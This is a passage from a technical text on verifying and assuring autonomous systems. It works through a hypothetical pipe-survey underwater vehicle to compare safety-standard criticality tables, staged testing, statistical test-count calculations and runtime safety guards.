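So far the pipe-survey company has chosen its methods by its own judgement. If it leaves out a difficult one, the harbour authority cannot easily tell whether the omission was reasonable or a shortcut. Safety standards limit this discretion because the methods a developer uses, and how rigorously, then depend on the harm a failure could do and the stage of development.

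The case for choosing methods this way is strong. Two competent teams that start from the same hazard should arrive at similar lists of methods, and an auditor can check their work against the list without being an expert on sonar. A team that is behind schedule cannot quietly drop a method, because it has to write down its reasons and get someone else to agree. A small company building its first safety device can use methods that other engineers adopted after their own failures. Most of the effort also goes to the components whose failure would do the most harm, even when engineers find other components more interesting.

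### From a hazard to a list of methods

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways the system could do harm and trace each one back to the components that could cause it. For example, the pipe vehicle could hit a mooring and set a boat adrift. This could happen if the network misses the mooring, the world model misplaces it, the planner routes the vehicle too close to it or the controller strays from the route, but only if the guard also fails to stop the vehicle.

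Each component then gets a criticality level. IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification and validation, calls these integrity levels. According to IEEE's (2024) summary, the current version sets process requirements for each level. The 2012 edition includes an example scheme with four levels, with 4 the most demanding. Engineers judge how bad an error's consequences would be and how likely it is that circumstances would arise in which the error matters, then look up the level.

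| Consequence | Reasonable | Probable | Occasional | Infrequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (such as loss of life) | 4 | 4 | 4 or 3 | 3 |
| Critical (such as major financial loss) | 4 | 4 or 3 | 3 | 2 or 1 |
| Marginal (such as some financial loss) | 3 | 3 or 2 | 2 or 1 | 1 |
| Negligible (such as inconvenience) | 2 | 2 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

Applying the scheme requires judgment. Six of the sixteen cells offer a choice of two levels, and two teams may disagree about whether an event is probable or occasional. Likelihood is especially hard to judge for a neural network, because teams must test the network to learn how often it errs, but the level is supposed to determine how thoroughly they test it.

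IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety functions, also has levels from 1 to 4, called safety integrity levels (SILs), but engineers derive them from how much a function has to reduce a risk. Suppose the pipe vehicle passes 1,000 moorings a year and its network misses 1 in 1,000, so the guard has to step in about once a year. If the harbour authority accepts one collision in 200 years, the guard may fail at most 1 in 200 times, provided that nothing makes the network and the guard fail together. For a function needed no more than once a year, a failure rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 corresponds to SIL 2. If the authority accepted only one collision in 2,000 years, the guard would need SIL 3.

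Part 3 of the standard gives tables of software methods for each level. Some entries from the 2010 edition are shown below. HR means highly recommended, R means recommended, NR means not recommended, and a dash means no recommendation for or against.

| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that reach every statement in the code | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests that take every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
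| Tests showing that each condition can change a decision by itself | R | R | R | HR |
| Static analysis | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |

A developer who leaves out a highly recommended method has to explain why and get the safety assessor's agreement. This rule exposes a gap in the plan for the pipe vehicle's guard, which includes model checking, static analysis and bench tests of response time, but no tests that reach every statement. The standard highly recommends such tests at SIL 2, so the company must either add them or justify the omission. It should add them, because they run the compiled program on the processor the vehicle will use, while model checking examines a model or the source code.

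The last row of the table concerns programs that use AI to correct faults in a running system, so it is not a ban on AI and does not apply to a network that labels sonar pictures. But the other rows were not written with such a network in mind either.

### Why the tables suit code better than neural networks

In their 2020 fortiss white paper, *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, Putzer and Wozniak point out that IEC 61508 covers risks from malfunctions but not a system's intended performance. The standard therefore excludes the network's most important failure, which is missing a rock even though its program runs correctly. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm caused by functions that work as designed but not well enough.

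The rows on code coverage show the mismatch most clearly. Conventional programs run different code for different inputs, so tests that take every branch exercise much of what the program can do. The program that runs a neural network does the same multiplications, additions and comparisons for every picture. A single sonar picture will usually reach every statement, and it will probably take both sides of every branch because some neurons give a positive number and the program sets others to zero. The developers could report 100 per cent coverage after one test and still know almost nothing about which rocks the network misses.

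Researchers have tried to measure how thoroughly a neural network has been tested by using neuron coverage, the percentage of its neurons that the test data activate. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, cite later research that found this measure insufficient. Testing every possible input is impossible because, by their count, a colour image of only 256 by 256 pixels can take 16,777,216 to the power of 65,536 different forms, a number with more than 473,000 digits.

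Putzer and Wozniak report that Salay and colleagues identified 34 methods for developing software units in the equivalent tables of ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508. The standard highly recommends 27 of them at its most critical level. Most of the methods could also apply to machine learning, and 7 needed adaptation. However, not every method that carries over improves the network itself. Initialising variables, which means giving each one a value before the program uses it, prevents faults in the code around the network but does not help the network recognise a rock.

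The older standards also assume a closed environment, according to Putzer and Wozniak, and Chance and colleagues find that current standards take too little account of uncertainty and autonomy. This affects even components that do not learn. For example, the pipe vehicle's decision agent may follow its rules perfectly in a situation that nobody considered when writing them.

These objections concern the contents of the tables, to which committees can add new rows. They do not undermine the principle that greater potential harm should require more rigorous work. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800:2024 defines nine safety properties for data, including accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence of datasets. A UN proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would use all nine as a common basis for verification. For the sonar network, checking representativeness would mean comparing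 the test pictures with the kinds of seabed in the survey area, which is far more informative than counting statements.

### VDE-AR-E 2842-61

VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, has adapted the tradition to what it calls autonomous/cognitive systems in a series of application guides, VDE-AR-E 2842-61. The current edition of the system-level part, VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025), dates from July 2025. The fortiss white paper inspired the series and explains its three levels.

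At the solution level, developers consider the system together with its users and surroundings. They decide how to share tasks between people and the machine, define how the machine should behave and set acceptance criteria for that behaviour. They also look for hazards at this level, because most hazards come from putting a system into an environment rather than from the system itself. The pipe vehicle's developers would consider the crew, the moorings and who may call off a survey.

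At the system level, developers divide the machine into subsystems and elements, repeating the step as often as the machine's complexity requires. At the technology level, specialists build each element as hardware, software or AI. They follow existing standards for hardware and software, and a separate template process, called a blueprint, for each AI method. Putzer and Wozniak argue that no single process can cover every AI method, because a deep image-recognition network has almost nothing in common with a planner that manipulates symbols.

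Developers carry trustworthiness down these levels as an attribute of the requirements. They first choose which aspects matter for the project, such as safety, security or privacy, and analyse the risks. They then give each resulting requirement a trustworthiness performance level, a single rating that stays with the requirement as they allocate it to smaller parts. The AI team receives the requirement and its rating. For a supervised neural network, the team prepares the data, designs and trains the network, tunes it on a validation set and checks it on a separate test set. It returns the finished element with an uncertainty confidence indicator, a value for how trustworthy the methods and measurements have shown the element to be.

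System integrators can compare the indicator with what they asked for. If the sonar network's indicator is too low, they can ask for more work on the network or change the design so that less depends on it. But the white paper leaves the indicator's detailed definition to later papers, so it does not explain how, for example, two misses in 3,000 encounters would be converted into a value. A single rating also does not show whether a requirement was given that rating for safety or for privacy, which call for different checks.

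The tracing also stops at the neural network. In conventional software, a developer can trace each requirement to the unit of code that implements it. A network has no such units, and its requirements are implicit in its training data. Putzer and Wozniak conclude that this kind of tracing is therefore not possible. An auditor can trace the 8-metre detection requirement from the 2-metre rule down to the network, but must then rely on measurements of the network's behaviour.

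### Newer guidance on AI

An international committee is preparing a more general specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for three situations: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from an AI-based system, and AI that helps engineers develop or verify safety functions. The pipe vehicle fits the second situation because its guard contains no AI. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

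The committee's earlier technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), offers information rather than requirements. It sorts AI technology by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to it fully, only with additional measures, or not at all, and sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect safety. This keeps the form of the old tables but considers the nature of the technology as well as the criticality of its use, which brings the standards tradition closer to choosing methods by how a component reasons.

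DO-178C, the established software standard in aviation, classifies failures from catastrophic to no effect. SAE and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, have been drafting a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper still ties requirements to criticality, because the objectives a developer has to meet depend on the assurance level. It covers machine learning that assists or works with people and leaves more autonomous systems for later, so it would be of limited use for a vehicle that surveys a pipe on its own.

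### Choosing methods by stage of development

Engineers often picture development as a V. Down the left side, they break requirements into designs for smaller and smaller parts. Up the right side, they assemble the parts and check each assembly against the design at the same height on the left. A method that suits one point on the V may be useless at another. For example, an engineer cannot measure a network's miss rate before the network is built.

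Ellis and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth and the US Army Research Laboratory mapped methods for autonomous systems that learn to three phases of this model. Methods in the development phase include ways to build in safety during training, such as cost-sensitive learning, which penalises some errors more than others. The pipe vehicle's developers could use it to penalise a missed mooring more than a false alarm, which only causes a detour. This makes finer distinctions than criticality levels, which give a component one rating even if some of its errors are harmless.

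For the acquisition phase, when a buyer tests the finished product, Ellis and colleagues favour automated test generation, particularly tools that search for scenarios near the boundary between success and failure. Researchers have tried one such tool on an autonomous surface vessel. In the sustainment phase, after the system enters service, developers can use runtime monitoring and resilience techniques, such as switching to another means of navigation when cameras become unreliable.

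The paper also suggests matching methods to the size of what is being tested. White-box methods, which need a model or the source code, work better for components. Black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, are often better for whole systems. The sonar network is an awkward case because its developers have full access to its parameters but still learn most about its miss rate by testing it on images.

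Ellis and colleagues call their mapping preliminary and had not yet tried it on a real system. Its categories also overlap. For example, they list formal methods under development but suggest that model checking may suit acquisition better. The mapping is more useful for finding gaps in a plan. From the number of references in each part of their paper, they conclude that most research had gone into development and that acquisition and sustainment needed more. A plan can have the same imbalance, with a dozen checks before delivery and none afterwards.

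VALU3S, a European research project on the safety and security of automated systems, produced a larger catalogue of methods, classified by properties such as stage of development, component type and evaluation environment. The catalogue helps developers find unfamiliar methods, but unlike a SIL table, it does not set minimum verification requirements.

### IEEE P2817 and the case for tailoring

IEEE SA's *IEEE Draft Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems* (P2817) reflects the view of some engineers that autonomous systems differ too much for any fixed table of methods. Users of the guide define their own verification process, at both component and system level, to suit their needs and resources. The guide covers writing specifications, verifying at different levels of abstraction, working with fault management and runtime guards, and providing evidence for licensing or certification.

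*IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems* (Arab, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026), an overview by several people involved in the draft, adds that users should consider the system's complexity and the uncertainty of its environment. Both are reasonable grounds for varying a process. For example, the pipe vehicle's company might need many more sonar trials in a busy harbour than along a pipe in open water, even if a collision would do the same damage in both places.

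Letting available resources shape the process is more questionable. A company that runs only 500 test encounters because it can afford no more has not shown a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, so it should make a weaker claim or restrict where the vehicle may work. P2817 is an IEEE guide, which describes good practice without making it mandatory, so an auditor could not fail a company simply for departing from it.

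Work on the guide has been slow. In October 2025, IEEE SA's *NesCom recommendations* (2025) supported extending the project to 31 December 2026. Arab and colleagues expected publication in 2026, and in June of that year *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) described the draft as nearly complete after six years. The guide is not on IEEE SA's (2026) list of standards approved on 4 June, 20 July and 17 September. Until companies have used the finished guide, there will be no evidence about whether two of them would build similar processes for similar systems.

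### What developers report doing

Evidence about practice is thin and fairly old. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous survey from April to June 2019. Of the 41 people who answered the question on certification, 24 per cent said their system had gone through certification. The standards they named were NASA's, a US security guide and internal ones.

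Of the 36 respondents who said which qualities they had verified and validated, 83 per cent named performance, 78 per cent correctness, 61 per cent robustness, 56 per cent safety and only 11 per cent security. Yet in a larger group of 97 respondents, 45 per cent rated the possible failures of their systems as catastrophic or hazardous and another 39 per cent as major. These figures suggest that high criticality did not reliably lead to the work that standards would require. Because the two groups are not the same, however, the figures do not show that the same people built dangerous systems and skipped the safety checks.

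Respondents mostly checked their autonomous components with informal methods: simulation, unit and integration testing, and manual reviews. Automated model analysis was the least used, at 3 per cent. Respondents wrote requirements in natural language more than twice as often as in a formal notation.

The researchers recruited survey respondents through their contacts, mailing lists and conferences, and 40 per cent of those who named an industry worked in space, so the sample may not represent other fields. Only 12 per cent of the components used machine learning, a share that has probably grown since 2019. The survey also did not compare failures in certified and uncertified systems, so it cannot show whether certification makes systems safer.

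### Criticality levels for the pipe vehicle

The company can now replace its provisional ratings with levels from the IEEE 1012 example scheme. The new levels assume that nobody dives in the survey area. Damage to a mooring counts as critical because a boat coming adrift can be very expensive. Loss of the vehicle counts as marginal.

| Component | Worst likely consequence of an error | Likelihood | Level | Rigour |
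|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar-image neural network | Critical: it misses a mooring | Occasional | 3 | High: outside assessors choose the test encounters and keep them from the developers |
| World model | Critical: it misplaces a mooring | Occasional | 3 | High: outside assessors choose the surveyed positions |
| Decision agent | Marginal: the battery runs out under water | Occasional | 2 | Medium: the developers run the model checker and a colleague reviews the requirements |
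| Path planner | Critical: its route passes too close to a mooring | Occasional | 3 | High: an outside reviewer checks that the theorem matches the requirement |
| Controller | Critical: the vehicle strays into a mooring | Infrequent | 2 | Medium: the developers run the tank tests and a colleague reviews the results |
| Runtime guard | Critical: it fails to stop the vehicle before a mooring | Occasional | 3, raised to 4 | Highest: a separate team repeats every check, and tests reach every statement and branch |

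Under the scheme, the guard's level is no higher than the network's, because an error in the guard matters only after something else has gone wrong. The company still raises it to level 4 and records that it did so because the guard has to catch errors from all the other components. The guard's IEEE level of 4 is consistent with its SIL of 2 because the two scales measure different things.

The decision agent drops from high to medium criticality, since a flat battery would mainly hurt the vehicle's owner. This affects the advice to put a company's only specialist on the agent and the guard, because by criticality the planner should come before the agent. But the agent takes little time to check, so the specialist can still check it first, then work on the planner's clearance proof instead of refining the agent's model further.

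The levels depend heavily on the operating conditions. If divers may be in the water, a collision could kill someone, so the consequence becomes catastrophic. The controller then goes from level 2 to level 3, and the network, the world model and the planner become "4 or 3". The company must either do more work or keep the vehicle out of the water while people are diving.

A criticality level shows how much confidence the company needs and who should check the work. It does not determine which kind of method to use, since the network and the planner are both level 3 but need quite different evidence.

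### Fixed tables or tailoring

Tables of recommended methods and fully customised processes are closer than they seem, because the tables in IEC 61508 already let developers depart from a highly recommended method if they give reasons that the assessor accepts. The main difference is that a developer using a table has to defend leaving something out, whereas under a fully customised process an outsider has to notice the gap and argue for filling it. Tables are better for a company under pressure to deliver and for a regulator with few specialists.

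The table is useful only if its rows are good. For the guard and the controller, the existing rows are sensible minimums, and the company has little reason to design its own. For the sonar network, the company could satisfy the coverage rows with a single picture, so insisting on them would use up money that should go on sea trials. The company will have to tailor the methods for the network until standards such as ISO/IEC TS 22440 provide something better.

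The harbour authority can still control that tailoring by setting the required result instead of the method. Its licence could specify the miss rate, the confidence level and the types of seabed, and require someone outside the company to choose the test encounters. The company could then use any training and testing tools, but it could not lower the target after seeing the results.

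## Testing components first and then larger assemblies

When a licence sets a miss rate, the company has to work out how to show that its system meets it. Test engineers would start with the sonar network alone, then test larger assemblies that contain it, using the results of each stage to plan the next. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this approach in detail for military systems that act physically in the world.

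### Why start small

An autonomous system can meet far more situations than anyone can stage. Weather, terrain, clutter and traffic all vary at once, and the Department of Defense estimates that their combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. If the pipe-survey company tested only the finished vehicle, a day at sea would cover a handful of them, and a near miss would leave it with six components to suspect. The Department therefore recommends widening the scope in four steps, which for the pipe vehicle would be:

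- a single AI component with the sensor that feeds it: the network and its sonar;
- an assembly of AI components, such as everything the platform needs to perceive its surroundings: the network and the world model;
- the complete platform: all six parts in the water;
- a team of systems: two vehicles surveying the same pipe.

Testing has a great advantage over proof for components like the network, because nobody has to define an obstacle in formal logic. The testers only need to know whether there was a rock in front of the sonar. They can test networks of any size, including those too large for the verifiers to handle, and software whose supplier will not release the code. Tests on real hardware can also expose mistakes in the models that proofs depend on. Testing is the only approach that covers all six of the vehicle's parts.

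Each step can reveal faults that the previous one could not. Suppose the pipe vehicle's software met the two-second limit between echo and braking on a laboratory computer, but takes 3.5 seconds on the vehicle's slower processor. At top speed the vehicle then travels 1.5 metres further than planned before it brakes, which is more than the 1 metre of slack in the network's 8-metre detection range. A test of the network's labels alone would miss this problem, because the labels are as good as before. The Department warns that even integration tests cannot detect every behaviour that emerges when components interact.

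### The test cycle

Within each step, testers alternate between large-sample methods, which examine many cases with little effort per case, and small-sample methods, which check a few cases under realistic conditions.

Suppose the company first runs the network on 200,000 simulated encounters. The network finds almost every rock wider than half a metre on any seabed, but it misses 2 per cent of rocks between 0.3 and 0.4 metres wide on gravel. It nearly always misses pebbles, which it does not have to report. More tests on large rocks or pebbles would teach the company very little, because it can already predict the results. The company therefore spends its expensive sea time on rocks between 0.3 and 0.4 metres wide on gravel, where the outcome is uncertain.

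It stages 50 of these encounters at sea. The simulation predicts one miss, but the network misses six. If the simulated rate were right, a result this bad would occur in fewer than one in 2,000 sets of 50 encounters. The Department of Defense advises that a mismatch usually indicates a flaw in the assumptions or models behind the large-sample tests. The testers find, say, that the simulator leaves out the sound that gravel scatters back. They correct it, rerun the 200,000 encounters and return to sea. Once the simulated and sea results agree, they add the world model and repeat the process.

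The correction could change whether the network meets its requirement. If small rocks on gravel make up 1 in 100 of the obstacles in the survey area, a 2 per cent miss rate adds 0.2 misses per 1,000 encounters, well below the limit of one. A 12 per cent rate adds 1.2, which exceeds the limit even if the network misses nothing else. Six misses in 50 give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but they are enough to show that the simulated figure was wrong.

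### Trading coverage against accuracy

Testers need both methods that cover many situations and methods that are highly accurate. According to the Department of Defense, a method can examine many diverse situations only by making simplifying assumptions. The most accurate tests are slow and expensive and cover few situations. The table lists the main methods and the most likely gap in each.

| Method | What testers do | What they may miss |
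|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-real-time simulation | Run the software through as many as trillions of generated scenarios | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Code-level robustness testing | Use a tool to search the source code for inputs that lead to unacceptable outputs | Whether those inputs would ever occur |
| Formal analysis | Prove guarantees about an algorithm or design | Differences between the model and the real system |
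| Processor-in-the-loop testing | Run the software on its real processor, with surroundings simulated in real time | Errors in the simulated surroundings |
| Live, virtual and constructive testing | Run the real vehicle among simulated targets or threats | How real objects would look to the sensors |
| Live developmental testing | Run the vehicle on a closed course and control what it meets | Situations that nobody thought to stage |
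| Operational testing | Use the vehicle in realistic exercises with its human operators | Rare situations |

The Department classes the first three as large-sample methods. It describes processor-in-the-loop testing as a check that decisions arrive in time, and leaves it off the list of small-sample methods. In practice it is a small-sample method, because a test that runs in real time cannot cover many cases. The list does include proofs that a design is correct by construction, which is odd because such a proof covers every case in its model.

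Given this trade-off, testers can choose the next method by looking for the biggest weakness in their existing evidence. They need a broader method if they are worried about situations they haven't tried, and a more accurate one if they doubt that their results would hold at sea.

The accuracy a simulator needs depends on the component. Scheidt (2016), in *A Holistic Look at Testing Autonomous Systems*, the conference talk that the Department cites for its process, argues that a simulator must be at least as detailed as the information the vehicle reasons with. Decision-making software usually works with abstractions, so a crude simulator is good enough. For example, a program that switches the pipe vehicle agent's three beliefs on and off can test the agent thoroughly. The sonar network needs simulated echoes with realistic texture and noise, which take far more work to produce and check.

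Even with a fast simulator, testers must choose which cases to run. Random sampling covers the possibilities evenly, but Scheidt considers it inefficient. An alternative is t-wise testing, which includes every combination of settings for any t factors. If 10 factors such as depth, current and seabed type have four settings each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 complete combinations. Pairwise testing (t = 2) has to cover only 720 combinations, 16 for each of the 45 pairs of factors, and each test covers 45 of them. A few dozen tests can therefore cover them all, although they may miss a fault that appears only with a particular combination of three settings. Recent approaches to assuring autonomous systems include combinatorial measures of how much of the input space tests have covered (Kuhn, 2024, *Challenges of Assured Autonomy*).

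Scheidt also suggests giving priority to faults that would cause a failure before a person could step in. If the pipe vehicle's crew need 30 seconds to notice a problem and send a command, they can help with a slowly draining battery but not when the vehicle is moving at 1 metre per second towards a rock 8 metres ahead. By this rule, testers would cover every obstacle scenario the vehicle could escape before spending time on the battery.

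### Tracing a failure to a component

When an assembly fails a test, the testers need to know which component to repair. Cognitive instrumentation provides this information by recording what happens inside the system as it perceives, reasons and plans. The Department of Defense recommends building this instrumentation into the system to capture sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps leading to each decision. Testers can then tell whether a failure came from a coding error, a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor.

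If the pipe vehicle passes 1.7 metres to the side of a rock whose position the testers have surveyed, they can compare the recorded data with each component's requirement.

| What the recording shows | Component at fault |
|---|---|
| The rock came within 8 m and never received an obstacle label | Sonar-image neural network |
| The rock received its label in time, but the map placed it 0.9 m from its true position | World model |
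| The map was accurate to 0.6 m, but the route passed 2.3 m from the mapped rock | Path planner |
| The route kept 3.0 m from the mapped rock, but the vehicle strayed 0.9 m from the route | Controller |

The recordings are just as useful when a test succeeds. If the planner chooses the 2.3-metre route but a current happens to push the vehicle away from the rock, the vehicle may pass at a safe distance. Someone watching from the boat would count the run as a success, but the recording would show that the planner broke its requirement. One run at sea can also provide evidence about several components, which matters when each run is expensive.

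Cognitive instrumentation works less well inside a neural network. The recording can show that the network labelled a rock as seabed, but not necessarily why. The Department says, for example, that a car might stop whenever its vision component detects a certain shade of red, because the network never learned that a stop sign also has a shape. A log of "stop sign" labels would not reveal this, and the Department accepts that testers may need separate tools for explaining AI. It also warns that the method adds engineering costs, can produce more data than testers can easily analyse, and currently lacks resources. A company should decide what to record before it builds or buys its components, since it may be unable to get the data from a supplier's sealed unit.

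### What the defence matrix leaves open

A Department of Defense matrix shows which of 29 methods help with each of 15 challenges. The methods include simulation, adversarial testing and assurance cases. The challenges include requirements, safety, data, black-box components and test coverage.

The pipe-survey company first has to decide which of the 15 challenges its path planner presents, because the methods are listed by challenge, not by type of component. Test coverage is clearly one, because the planner must work with any map. Whether the planner is also a black box depends on how complicated its search is and who wrote it. The sonar network is certainly a black box, and for that challenge the Department lists ten methods, including AI model testing, adversarial testing and cognitive instrumentation. The crosses do not show which of the ten is most effective, how much of each would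 be enough or which the company could leave out.

The test team has to make all these decisions, and the Department tells it to tailor the process to the system. A good team may do this better than it would by following any table. But the matrix, unlike the tables in IEC 61508, does not require the team to justify leaving a method out. The Department doesn't claim that its methods guarantee success. It expects the staged process to save more in later repairs than it costs. This is plausible, but the Department's account of the process includes no measured comparison with another way of testing.

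### How many tests a claim needs

Testers can calculate how much evidence one kind of claim requires. Suppose the network misses a proportion p of the obstacles it meets. It finds each one with probability 1 − p, so the probability of n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the company wants to claim with confidence C that the miss rate is below p, a network that misses exactly p must have no more than a 1 − C chance of passing by luck:

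(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed failure rate is below | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | Failure-free tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

At 95 per cent confidence, the answer is always close to 3 divided by p. For the sonar network, the plan rounds the 2,995 encounters in the table up to about 3,000.

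Engineers have applied this calculation to the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a statistical test of this software that a utility offered its regulator. The software was allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The formula gives 4,603 failure-free demands at 99 per cent confidence, and the test required 5,000. Both sides agreed that the utility's simulator was statistically representative of real demands and that they could tell whether each response was correct.

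The pipe-survey company would have to meet the same two conditions, and its tests would also have to be independent. Twenty pictures of one rock, taken as the vehicle passes, count as one encounter, because whatever hides the rock in one picture will probably hide it in the next.

Making the encounters representative is harder, because the test cycle leads testers to focus on small rocks on gravel, while the formula assumes that obstacles appear in the same proportions as in service. The company therefore needs two sets of encounters. The developers choose the first to find weaknesses, and the outside assessors draw the second at random from the survey area to measure the miss rate. Only the second set counts towards the 2,995. If the vehicle meets 20 suitable obstacles a day, collecting that set takes 150 days at sea.

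The company may be able to shorten this with importance sampling, in which testers deliberately over-represent the difficult cases, then weight the results by how often those cases really occur. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) mentions the method as partial relief when estimating a rare event's probability would take a very large number of simulations. A random set of 2,995 encounters would contain only about 30 small rocks on gravel. The testers could instead stage 600 and give each a twentieth of its normal weight. But the result would depend on the estimate that these rocks make up 1 in 100 obstacles, and an error in that estimate would directly affect the calculated miss rate.

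### After a failed test

Littlewood and Wright point out that if the network misses an obstacle during the 2,995 encounters, retraining it and repeating the same test can be too lenient, because even an inadequate network will eventually pass if it is tested often enough. Suppose the company retrains its network nine times without improving it, and all ten versions have a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent.

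Their solution is to base the length of the next test on the record of failures. If the reactor software failed on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version would have to handle a further 5,635 demands without failure, well above the original number. A failure on the very first demand would raise this to 6,634. If the software failed only at the end of the original test, 2,033 more would be enough, because the earlier successes still count.

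The last part of this rule is risky for a neural network. Littlewood and Wright assume that repairing a fault does not introduce a worse one, which is reasonable if a programmer corrects one line of code. Retraining can change all of a network's parameters, so the new version might miss rocks that the old one found. A cautious company would therefore test the retrained network on at least the full 2,995 encounters without a miss, and on more if the rule requires more. On the plan's 95 per cent criterion, one miss raises the total to about 4,740 encounters. After a miss on the 500th, the retrained network would need about 4,240 new encounters without a miss. After a miss on the 2,900th, the rule would require only about 1,840, but the company should still require 2,995.

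### Failure rates too low to test

The formula also shows that testing is impractical for very low miss rates. At 20 obstacles a day, the pipe vehicle would need about 410 years to demonstrate a miss rate below 1 in a million.

The classic objection to relying on tests comes from *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. The paper considers systems such as flight controls, which may need a failure probability as low as 1 in a billion for a 10-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Testing 10 copies at once, about as many as most budgets allow, would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114,000 years, and even testing 10,000 copies would reduce it only to 114 years.

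They also examined three apparent shortcuts. One is to record how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs and to extrapolate the trend. For one real program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Another is to run tests faster than real time. This can work for a system that receives one input a day, but a flight control system receives ten or more a second, and testers also have to check whether each answer is correct.

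A third approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers also can't confirm independence at the level they need. Butler and Finelli note that if two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not show it.

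Defenders of testing can fairly reply that many systems do not need such extreme reliability. The reactor software was allowed 1 failure in 1,000 demands because the reactor had other lines of defence, including a simple backup without software. The pipe vehicle's network has a similar target because the runtime guard backs it up, and the Department of Defense likewise accepts weaker evidence about the rest of a system that has a validated guard. Butler and Finelli, who object to measuring ultra-low failure rates, accept that moderate ones can be measured.

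A second reply is that computers have become much faster. Twenty years after giving a similar warning, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They rejected any fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. However, they found that the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the means of judging whether each answer is right. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than 1 demand in a billion. To demonstrate this at 95 per cent confidence would, by the formula, take about 3 billion failure-free tests.

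For the pipe vehicle, the simulator is the weak point of this reply. Suppose 1 obstacle in 10,000 is a loose fishing net, the simulator contains no nets, and the network always misses them. The network could pass three million simulated encounters without a miss. That would seem to show a miss rate below 1 in a million, but the true rate would be at least 100 times higher. The sea trials would probably not expose the error, because there is a 74 per cent chance that none of their 2,995 encounters involves a net. The company should therefore use its simulated encounters to look for failures and claim only the miss rate that its sea trials support.

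## Using runtime guards so that less trust is needed

Sea trials of a practical length can show that the pipe vehicle's network misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 1,000. If the harbour authority wants collisions to be much rarer than that, the company can look for stronger evidence about the network or design the vehicle so that a missed obstacle seldom leads to a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for the second approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025).

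### The case for relying less on learned components

Bloomfield and Rushby first argue that a clean test record is weak evidence of reliability. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about even. Aircraft software has to be far more reliable than any such test could show, so engineers justify their confidence in it by also examining its design. They work out what each part must do, why the design achieves it and whether the code follows the design. If this makes them 95 per cent confident that the software contains no faults, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that after n hours without a failure, another 10n hours without one are likely.

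Nobody can examine a neural network in this way, because its developers cannot explain why it labels one rock correctly and might mislabel the next. More testing adds to the record but does not provide that explanation. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should assume little about the network and apply their strongest methods to a simpler guard, whose design they can understand completely. They call this the dependability perspective. In what they call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers instead seek assurance for the learned component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby see the two as ends of a spectrum and accept that most real systems will need some of both.

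A runtime guard with a few dozen rules is small enough for a model checker to cover completely, and the proof still holds after the company retrains its network. Engineers have long guarded against bought-in software of uncertain quality in much the same way.

### How a guard takes over

The cognitive component proposes an action, and the guard checks it against a safety condition. If the action passes, the system carries it out. If it fails, the guard blocks it and hands control to a fallback that engineers have already verified, such as braking to a halt. The guard has to act while the fallback can still work. For example, a guard that waited until the pipe vehicle was 2 metres from a rock would be too late, because the vehicle needs 2 metres to stop from top speed.

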